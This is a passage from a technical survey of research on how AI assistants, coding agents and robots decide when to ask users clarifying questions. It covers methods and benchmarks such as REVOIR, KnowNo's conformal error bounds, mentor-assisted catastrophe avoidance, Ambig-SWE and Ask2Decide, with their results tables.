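REVOIR's answers here are about as good as ReAct's, but it asks the user questions about half as often. With looser limits on message length, REVOIR's score for final answers rose to 55.3, but it asked 5.6 questions. The highest score for final answers, 56.4, came from running ReAct 20 times at each step and choosing among the results, which took more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR did at the setting where it used the most.

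The best method therefore depends on how much a user minds being asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question or correction and compared the best setting of every method. REVOIR scored highest when the penalty was above 0.8 points with final answers, or above 0.2 points with corrections, and few users would set the penalty lower than that.

With GPT-5.4-mini and a larger Llama model, REVOIR also scored higher than ReAct under both rules. REIGN and the method that asks until it is confident scored close to REVOIR when answers were final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

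The change between the two rules tests whether an assistant accounts for the information it can get from corrections. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, at all seven cost settings in the study. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven settings, but rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, at the setting in the table. ReAct asked more questions when the user could correct it, even though its prompt explicitly allowed it to answer sooner and rely on corrections.

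A correction helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. To check the simulated user, nine people read conversations along with a statement of what the user had meant, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with the stated meaning. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users would accept some wrong answers that the simulated user rejects, which would make acting first less useful than REVOIR assumes.

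REVOIR performed well with inattentive users. In another test, the simulated user responded to one question in five with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's internal user model did not account for. REVOIR still scored highest when answers were final, and its scores fell less than ReAct's as such remarks became more common.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons longer notices more ambiguity and asks more often. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the "low" level, the model asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question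 as they have read it, instead of considering whether it could be read another way.

That seems plausible, but asking less isn't always a mistake. When asked about Santa, Gemini listed the actors from four versions of the story. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the interactive methods, including REVOIR. The scoring favoured listing several answers because it didn't penalise length or irrelevant detail, as long as the response stayed on topic. Someone skimming search results may not mind reading four names, but an assistant that has to share a file with Sam can't send it to four people with that name.

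Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it knew the user could correct it. The researchers list this as a quirk of the model, but it is also the best choice under the calculation when a wrong answer does no harm and a correction burdens the user about as much as a question.

GPT-5's performance at Battleship shows that a reasoning model can ask good questions. In that game, the model knows from the rules that the board is hidden and that it can ask questions. An ordinary request can have a second meaning without any sign of it, so the model has to think of that meaning before it can weigh whether to ask. REVOIR makes the model list the possible meanings first.

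### Breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

The other experiment used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen that Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) built to test whether household assistants ask about preferences. The assistant has to make a breakfast, such as an omelette or coffee and toast, using written commands. ADAPT has 16 imaginary people, each with about 14 preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks before food. Five or six usually apply to each task. A language model plays the person, and small programs check which preferences the assistant satisfied.

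Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant for these tasks, using a method called Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model with access to the person's preferences suggests an action at each step. When the assistant would have done something else, the program prompts it for a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the question might be about toppings. The program keeps the question if it makes the teacher's action sufficiently more probable, and DPO then trains the assistant to prefer asking that question to taking its original action.

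Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same tasks with the same base model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They gave some versions of REVOIR example profiles of the people in the "familiar" group below, who are also the people Reflection-DPO was trained on.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
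| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 43 to 44% for the assistant trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the assistant that asked before every action, which wasted some of its questions on things it could have checked, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

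Two details make the comparison less clear-cut. The 58.8% is for people whose own profiles were among the examples in the prompt, so the results for new people are a fairer test. Reflection-DPO's training also doesn't penalise questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the model asks more than it needs to.

Much of REVOIR's advantage also seems to come from how it represents its beliefs about what the person wants. The versions in the table keep a list of 16 possible preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. Another version used the same calculation to decide whether to ask, but kept six complete profiles and chose between them. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than the same language model with ordinary prompting. No assistant in the experiment combined the list of separate preferences with a simpler rule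 for asking, so the results don't show how much the value-of-information calculation adds.

REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated that one more answer would hardly improve the breakfast. The penalty for asking was too small to explain why it asked so few. The researchers set it at 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. The assistant that was given the preferences scored 6.7 points higher for familiar people and 9.5 points higher for new ones, so some useful questions probably remained.

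### Looking one question ahead

One possible reason REVOIR stops too early is that it looks only one question ahead. It assumes that it will act as soon as it has the answer, which can make a useful question look worthless.

Suppose an assistant is choosing a present. A gift voucher is worth 0.6. A shirt is worth 1, but only in the right size and colour, each of which has two equally likely options. A shirt chosen blindly is worth 0.25 on average. Asking about either the size or the colour would raise that to 0.5, still less than the voucher, so neither question seems to gain anything on its own. REVOIR would therefore buy the voucher and earn 0.6. Asking both questions, with 0.1 deducted for each, and then buying the shirt would earn 0.8.

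Looking further ahead would solve this, but the number of simulated answers grows quickly. With five questions at each step and five simulated answers to each, looking two steps ahead would require 25 × 25 = 625 simulated answers instead of 25. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

They also had to simplify the kitchen tasks. In ADAPT, an assistant can normally ask at any point, but REVOIR had to ask all its questions before taking any action, so unlike the pie-baking robot, it couldn't wait for the best moment. At the start, the assistant knows the layout of the rooms but not which foods are in the cupboards, so it may ask about a kind of milk that the kitchen doesn't have. The researchers think this put REVOIR at a disadvantage, since the other assistants could ask along the way.

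Neither experiment included a wrong action that does lasting harm, the third case in the example of the two Sams. The theory can count such harm as part of the cost, but in the tests with corrections, only long messages had a cost. Each message had no cost up to a limit, which in most tests was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. The cost then rose to 1 at twice that length. Ten short questions would therefore add no cost, even though the user would have to stop and answer ten times.

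The conversations involved no real users, so the experiments couldn't measure how much a question burdens a person. REVOIR takes that burden as given, and small differences in it can change the decision. When the user can correct the assistant and no harm is done, sharing the file first is better if the burden is set at 0.05, but asking first is better if it is set at 0.03. Unlike some methods for robots, REVOIR also doesn't bound how often it will act wrongly.

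## KnowNo: asking for help with a bound on errors

Someone who uses a robot may care more about how often it gets a job wrong than about its average reward. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which lets the user pick an acceptable error rate, such as 15%. The robot then asks for help often enough to stay below that rate.

Some earlier agents learned when to ask by weighing penalties, as REVOIR does. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated household agent that could ask where it was, where its goal was, or for an easier goal on the way. Each request carried a fixed penalty. In homes it hadn't seen during training, asking made the agent up to seven times as likely to succeed. A designer could make the agent more careful by raising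 the penalty for failure, but couldn't set a maximum failure rate, such as 15%.

### Which bowl goes in the microwave?

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows.

1. Propose steps. A language model suggests four different next steps, A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
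2. Score them. The program asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability of each letter. Ren and colleagues used letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length as well as its meaning.
3. Drop the unlikely ones. The program removes every option that scores below a cut-off.
4. Act or ask. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

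In a simplified case, the robot has four options and a cut-off of 0.30. If the scores are 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one, and 0.10 and 0.05 for two other steps, both bowls remain and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Only one option would remain, so the robot would act.

Language-model planners for robots existed before KnowNo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, SayCan, which combined the model's score for each step with an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out. KnowNo added a principled way to choose the cut-off.

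### Setting the cut-off from past examples

The method is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. It needs calibration examples, which are past situations where someone has marked the correct option. Let $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ be the model's score for the correct option $y_i$ in example $x_i$. The program computes

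$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

which is high when the model gave the right answer a low score. With $N$ examples and an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, it sorts these numbers from low to high and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this number $\hat q$. The cut-off is $1-\hat q$.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 15%, the position is 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th number is 0.70, the cut-off is 0.30.

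To see why this works, add the new situation to the 99 old ones. If all 100 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to land in any position when the program sorts them. It has an 85% chance of landing in the first 85, and the correct option then scores at least 0.30 and stays in the set. In symbols, if $C(x)$ is the set of remaining options,

$$\Pr(y \in C(x)) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. A poor model gives correct options low scores, which lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two option letters, the robot's plans still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

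A job with several steps needs a different calibration, because being right 85% of the time at each of three steps could mean finishing only 61% of jobs (0.85³). Ren and colleagues therefore scored each calibration job by the lowest score among its correct steps. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the 85% holds for the whole job.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85% target is an average over situations. If one case in five is ambiguous, a robot could meet it by being right in 95% of clear cases and 45% of ambiguous ones.

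The calibration examples might also be unusually easy by chance. Ren and colleagues chose a stricter cut-off to allow for this, so that a set of 400 examples had a 99% chance of giving the promised rate. By their formula, this means aiming for about 89% to be confident of 85%.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot carries out the physical action successfully. It also counts every error equally, so heating the metal bowl counts the same as putting a drink in the wrong drawer. REVOIR's calculation could account for how serious each error is.

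A bound on errors does not limit how many questions the robot needs to ask. If the model's scores are true probabilities, KnowNo keeps the average number of remaining options as low as possible. This doesn't necessarily minimize how often the robot asks, since it interrupts someone whether two options remain or four.

### Tests on tables and in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined score exceeds a chosen level. At a level of 0.85, this rule would keep two options in the case with scores of 0.80 and 0.10, so the robot would ask an unnecessary question.

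In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as moving "a few blocks" or putting one object "next to" another. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. Users could not set a target with the method that asked the language model directly whether it was certain.

Two further tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes after being told only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot fetched or threw away objects in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues tuned the simpler rule to make plans as good as KnowNo's, so that they could compare how much help each method asked for.

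| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, target 75%: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Food sorting: simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen, target 85%: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen: simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

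KnowNo's plans met both targets, and its rate of asking for help was about 14 percentage points lower. It still asked at least once in 92% of food-sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot's task completion rate fell short of 85% because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

The kitchen figures also show why people shouldn't assume a plan is right just because the robot didn't ask for help. The robot acted alone in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from the tasks where it acted alone, about 39% of the plans it made without help were wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

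KnowNo also requires people's attention before the robot starts work, because someone has to label the calibration examples. Labelling took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for 400 longer ones. Ren and colleagues expect home users to supply these labels by telling the robot what they really meant.

### When new situations differ from the old ones

The bound on errors holds only if the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose the robot moves to a house where people use nicknames for their dishes, and the correct option now scores at least 0.30 only 60% of the time. The error rate becomes 40%, and the method doesn't alert anyone because the robot has no information about which option was correct.

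Researchers have described this problem in several fields. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the type of image changed, as it might between clinics. It also warns that the guarantee can fail when the frequency of each diagnosis changes. For robots, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists possible changes such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and differences in how operators behave.

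*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that an update to the AI system can have the same effect. If the change is mild and developers can estimate it, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new cases. Otherwise they need new examples. The paper also shows that a small calibration set limits what developers can guarantee. With 82 examples, no useful cut-off can guarantee 99%, however good the agent is.

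### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

KnowNo takes the language model as it is. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the model to need less help. During training, their program repeatedly recalculates the cut-off $\delta$. When the correct action scores above it, the model pays a penalty if the strongest wrong action does too:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{rival}} - \delta).$$

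When the correct action scores below the cut-off, this penalty all but disappears, and ordinary training raises the correct action's score first.

They tested a small Gemma model in a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". With a 95% target, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the extra penalty cut it further to 9.7%. Most of the reduction came from teaching the model the task, but the penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any help from 41% to 50%.

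Wang and colleagues then changed the grid and replaced the objects with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, but kept the old cut-off. The agent succeeded in 98% of missions and asked at 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the kinds of mission stayed the same, and the theory does not guarantee that the agent would do as well after another change.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. The robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a language model that can process images describes each result in words. The options also include "none of the above". If one movement remains after the cut-off, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and later learns from the correction.

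For example, someone may ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the robot has imagined movements only to the right-hand hole, it needs to consider that the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues prompt the model to list such hidden intentions before scoring the options. When prompted only to reason step by step, the model treated almost every request as ambiguous and asked for help nearly every time.

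In a task with cups, people intervened for 6% of the robot's steps when it chose when to ask for help, compared with 10% when they watched and chose when to step in. The 6% counts a spoken question as a single step, which assumes that questions are quick to answer. The comparison also doesn't measure the effort of constantly watching the robot to decide when to step in. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after the robot learns from a correction, because its behaviour has changed.

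*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies the same idea to a chatbot. A language model scores how ambiguous the user's request is, and the chatbot keeps asking questions until the score passes a calibrated threshold. This guarantees, with at least the chosen probability, that the request will be clear by the time the chatbot answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will be right.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

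An error rate of 15% may be acceptable for sorting toy food, but if any error destroys the kitchen, a robot with that rate has only a 20% chance of getting through ten independent tasks (0.85¹⁰). Most learning algorithms have a similar problem because they learn by trial and error, which assumes that errors are recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't recover but can ask a mentor, as an AI doctor might ask a human doctor.

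At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows it what to do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up: a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps leaves a 37% chance of survival. The agent's *regret* is how much worse its chance is than the mentor's, whose policy is $\pi^m$:

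$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. In one example, situations are spread along a line with 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. Over a million steps, the agent asks about 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so about 450,000 of its actions are wrong. Even if each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid one.

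### Why the agent can ask less and less

The positive result needs situations to have something in common. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe here. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between them and $L$ limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. If the mentor has advised on a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for example, the same advice is probably safe for a similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

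Their algorithm asks the mentor for help at random from time to time, and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answer. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake.

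For two possible actions and situations described by $n$ numbers, the main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \lesssim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] \lesssim T^{\,1-1/(4n+2)}.$$

Here $Q_T$ is the number of questions, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, apart from constant and logarithmic factors". Both bounds are higher when the mentor's kind of policy is harder to learn or when situations are more concentrated. The bound on regret also grows with $L$, and the bound on questions grows with the greatest distance between two situations. As $T$ grows, the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole period approaches zero. So does the share of steps on which the agent asks, because $Q_T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

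The table shows the pattern for $n=1$. The factors left out can be large, so only the changes between rows matter.

| Steps | Distance that counts as unfamiliar | Mistakes | Total extra risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 × $L$ | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 × $L$ | 3% |

When the agent has more steps ahead of it, it uses a stricter standard of familiarity, so its mistakes become more numerous but much less dangerous. Questions about unfamiliar situations become rarer because each answer also covers similar situations, and the range of situations is limited, so the answers eventually cover all of it. The agent can also make random checks less often because it has more steps over which to learn from them.

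### The assumptions behind the theorem

The agent must start with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. It then doesn't need a prior over possible worlds, which caused trouble for the baking robot, but an incomplete set of policies could cause similar trouble. The set must also be learnable in a standard sense, meaning either that an opponent could force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner (finite Littlestone dimension), or that the set meets a weaker condition (finite VC dimension) and situations don't cluster too tightly.

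The mentor must always be available and follow a fixed policy. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will be about as safe as the mentor, so a tired supervisor who approves things without looking would be a poor choice.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the follow-up, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In its simplest example, the first action leads permanently to "Heaven" or "Hell". An agent that tries the wrong action to see what happens loses the reward of every later step. The paper proves that an agent's average reward approaches the mentor's if the agent keeps its total irreversible damage low enough.

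The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving that share takes 16 times as many steps when one number describes each situation, and about four million times as many when ten numbers do. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. The paper therefore describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use, and suggests giving the agent an initial set of examples so that it doesn't have to learn every region by asking.

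## Agents given incomplete tasks: Ambig-SWE and Ask2Decide

An agent can ask for missing information only if it realises that something is missing. A programmer reporting a bug may leave out the error message, and a dispatcher may forget to say that one van is in the garage. Neither request looks incomplete to someone who doesn't know about the message or the van. Two benchmarks test whether agents notice such gaps and fill them by asking.

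Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. The issues come from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test in which an agent edits a project's code and hidden tests check the result. GPT-4o rewrote each issue, keeping its technical terms but removing most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. The researchers then compared three conditions:

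- Full: the agent gets the original description.
- Hidden: the agent gets the reduced description and has nobody to ask.
- Interaction: the agent gets the reduced description and can question a simulated user, who has the original one.

GPT-4o played the user. It could answer from the original issue and name the files that needed changing. When asked for anything else, it replied that it didn't have the information.

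All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask, up to 74% more. None did as well as with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

These percentages are shares of the score with full descriptions, not of the loss caused by reduced ones. For example, a model that solved 60 issues with full descriptions, 40 with reduced ones and 53 after asking would reach 88% of its full score but recover only 13 of the 20 issues it had lost.

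Asking didn't save the agents any work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. Being unable to ask may hurt performance more in practice than in this test, because Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from what it already knew about these public projects. But GPT-4o removed more detail from the issues than people usually leave out, which could make the effect smaller in practice.

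### Noticing that something is missing

The prompt in that experiment required the agents to ask questions. Without such a prompt, they almost never did. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the reduced description and allowed questions. A mild prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one told it asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked within its first three turns.

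| Model | Mild prompt: reduced issue | Mild prompt: full issue | Strong prompt: reduced issue | Strong prompt: full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of issue apart without asking more needless questions. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, and DeepSeek almost stopped asking. Qwen 3 Coder solved about as many ordinary SWE-Bench issues as Claude Sonnet 4 but never asked, so skill at programming doesn't seem to make a model ask questions.

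### Which questions helped

Specific questions about what the software should do or how it was failing were the most useful. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked six. Llama asked between two and three, but they were often general, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek asked about implementation details that the person who reported the bug often couldn't know.

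Some agents also asked which files to change, though they could have worked this out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it got this information and 38% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in other ways. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names. It acknowledged the answer, then searched the code again and found the same files.

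Asking good questions was not enough, as STaR-GATE and the Battleship study also found. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%.

### Plans that depend on what one person knows

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a coding agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks where only a person has the missing facts. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft.

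Each task has three roles. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, such as distances and vehicle capacities. The operator, a person or a simulated user, knows a few facts that the records lack, such as that a truck broke down this morning or that a carer's listed certificate has lapsed. The judge, a program, checks every plan against the true conditions.

The agent knows that its first plan will count, so it has a reason to ask questions before planning. The operator can send up to 15 messages and should answer only questions about a specific object. For example, the operator should answer "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not "Any other constraints?" If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent may revise it twice.

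Other benchmarks also withhold information. As Tang and colleagues describe them, QuestBench tests whether a model can pick the one question a puzzle requires, and OR-Clarify tests whether it recovers the withheld requirements of an optimisation problem. Neither scores the plan the agent makes afterwards.

### Calculating which facts matter

Planning problems suit this kind of test because a solver, a program that finds the best plan, can calculate what each missing fact is worth. If $f(x)$ is the true cost of plan $x$ and $z$ is the cost of the best plan, the loss is

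$$\ell(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{f(x)-z}{|z|}\right\},$$

or 1 if nobody can carry out the plan. Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether fact $h$ holds. The fact's *regret* is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is false}),\; \ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is true})\}.$$

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km, but the shortest one that gets a van back by its 10:00 deadline is 120 km. The longer route is safe, but if there is no deadline after all, it is 20% longer than necessary, so the regret is 0.2. An agent that has never heard of the deadline will choose the 100 km route, bring the van back late and lose 1. A fact with a small regret can therefore ruin the plan of an agent that doesn't suspect it.

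Regret is similar to the value of information, but it measures the worst case and doesn't require probabilities. It is zero when the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about that price gains nothing. Asking about the price of maltose can help, because it does change the best blend.

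A fact's value also depends on what the agent already knows. In one task, two vehicles give people lifts, and an unwritten rule says that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. The regret for this rule is zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other facts. For vehicle 1's deadline, regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss facts like the ride limit, which become valuable only once the agent knows other facts.

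Many facts that change the plan have a "twin", a fact that has the same form but concerns another object and doesn't affect the plan. In the lift task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline affects the plan. An agent can learn both deadlines by asking about everything, but if it thinks about its plan, it should ask about vehicle 1.

### First plans that nobody could carry out

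Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks with a simulated operator. Each model also made a plan with every fact provided at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Average loss: first plan | After revisions | With all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
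| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5 to 28% of their plans were infeasible. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information rather than an inability to plan, although DeepSeek and GLM struggled with the largest problems even with all the facts.

The models showed little sense of which facts mattered. Before making their first plans, the three that regularly asked questions had learned 39 to 52% of the facts that change the plan and 32 to 41% of the twins. GLM had learned almost nothing. Some of these facts came up without the model asking, but the gap was about as small when the researchers counted only facts the model had asked about.

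Learning half of the important facts is rarely enough. Each task has about three, and an agent with an independent 52% chance of learning each would learn all three only 14% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol found the best plan on its first attempt in 28% of tasks, and did much better on the easy ones. On 17 larger tasks with many named flights, ships or clients, it asked more questions (11 on average) but didn't choose them any better, learning 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

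OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Tang and colleagues didn't test this model, but Ask2Decide would be a good test of the claim because it measures this ability directly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can also keep working on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply.

The rule against general questions makes the test harder than many real conversations. A dispatcher who hears "Is anything different today?" would probably mention the broken truck. The rule is needed to measure whether an agent can work out what to ask, but in practice an agent should start with the general question. The study also didn't test people in the agent's role, so it doesn't show how well a person with the same records would have done.

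Revising the plan helped every model, including GLM, which asked almost no questions. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan is at fault. An agent that guesses can therefore end up with a final score almost as good as that of one that asks, which is why the benchmark scores the first plan.

### What people say after a wrong plan

In a separate study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the plans. The participants weren't dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them the facts in writing, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and optional hints about which fact a question was about.

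After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model with an ordinary prompt played the operator, 7% of its replies did. People's replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters compared with the model's 35, not counting spaces and punctuation.

DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible more often with the simulated operator (48% of sessions) than with people (33%). After revisions, the plan was still infeasible in 6% of sessions with the simulated operator and 8% with people. People may have been less strict about refusing general questions, and the simulated operator was more helpful once a plan had failed.

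Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic operator, CALOP, which writes each reply in three steps.

1. Choose the behaviour. A program decides at random whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, how long the reply should be and how many facts it may contain. The probabilities come from how often nine of the participants did each of these things.
2. Choose the content. A language model picks the facts that the agent's message asked about.
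3. Write the reply. The language model writes it at the chosen length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

When CALOP replied to a wrong plan, it left out the fact that would have corrected the plan 48% of the time, close to the human rate. Across 11 measures, such as length and the number of facts disclosed, it differed from people on average about half as much as the ordinary simulated operator did. It was slightly less accurate, with 1.1% of its answers wrong or invented.

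This match may be slightly overstated, because the comparison included the nine people whose behaviour had set the probabilities. DeepSeek's final plans were about as good with CALOP as with people, but its first plans may not have been. In another test, on 24 tasks, 16 of its first plans were infeasible with CALOP and 14 with the ordinary simulated operator, which had already led to more infeasible first plans than people did. The rates of 58 to 98% may therefore be higher than they would be with real users. But the basic finding also held in the sessions with people, where the share of infeasible first plans rose from 6% when DeepSeek had all the facts to 33% when it had to ask.

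### When a simulated user is too helpful

Customer service shows a similar gap. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a popular test of AI agents, and compared them with 31 simulated users. All of them talked to the same agent, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as the customer, completing up to 77.8%.

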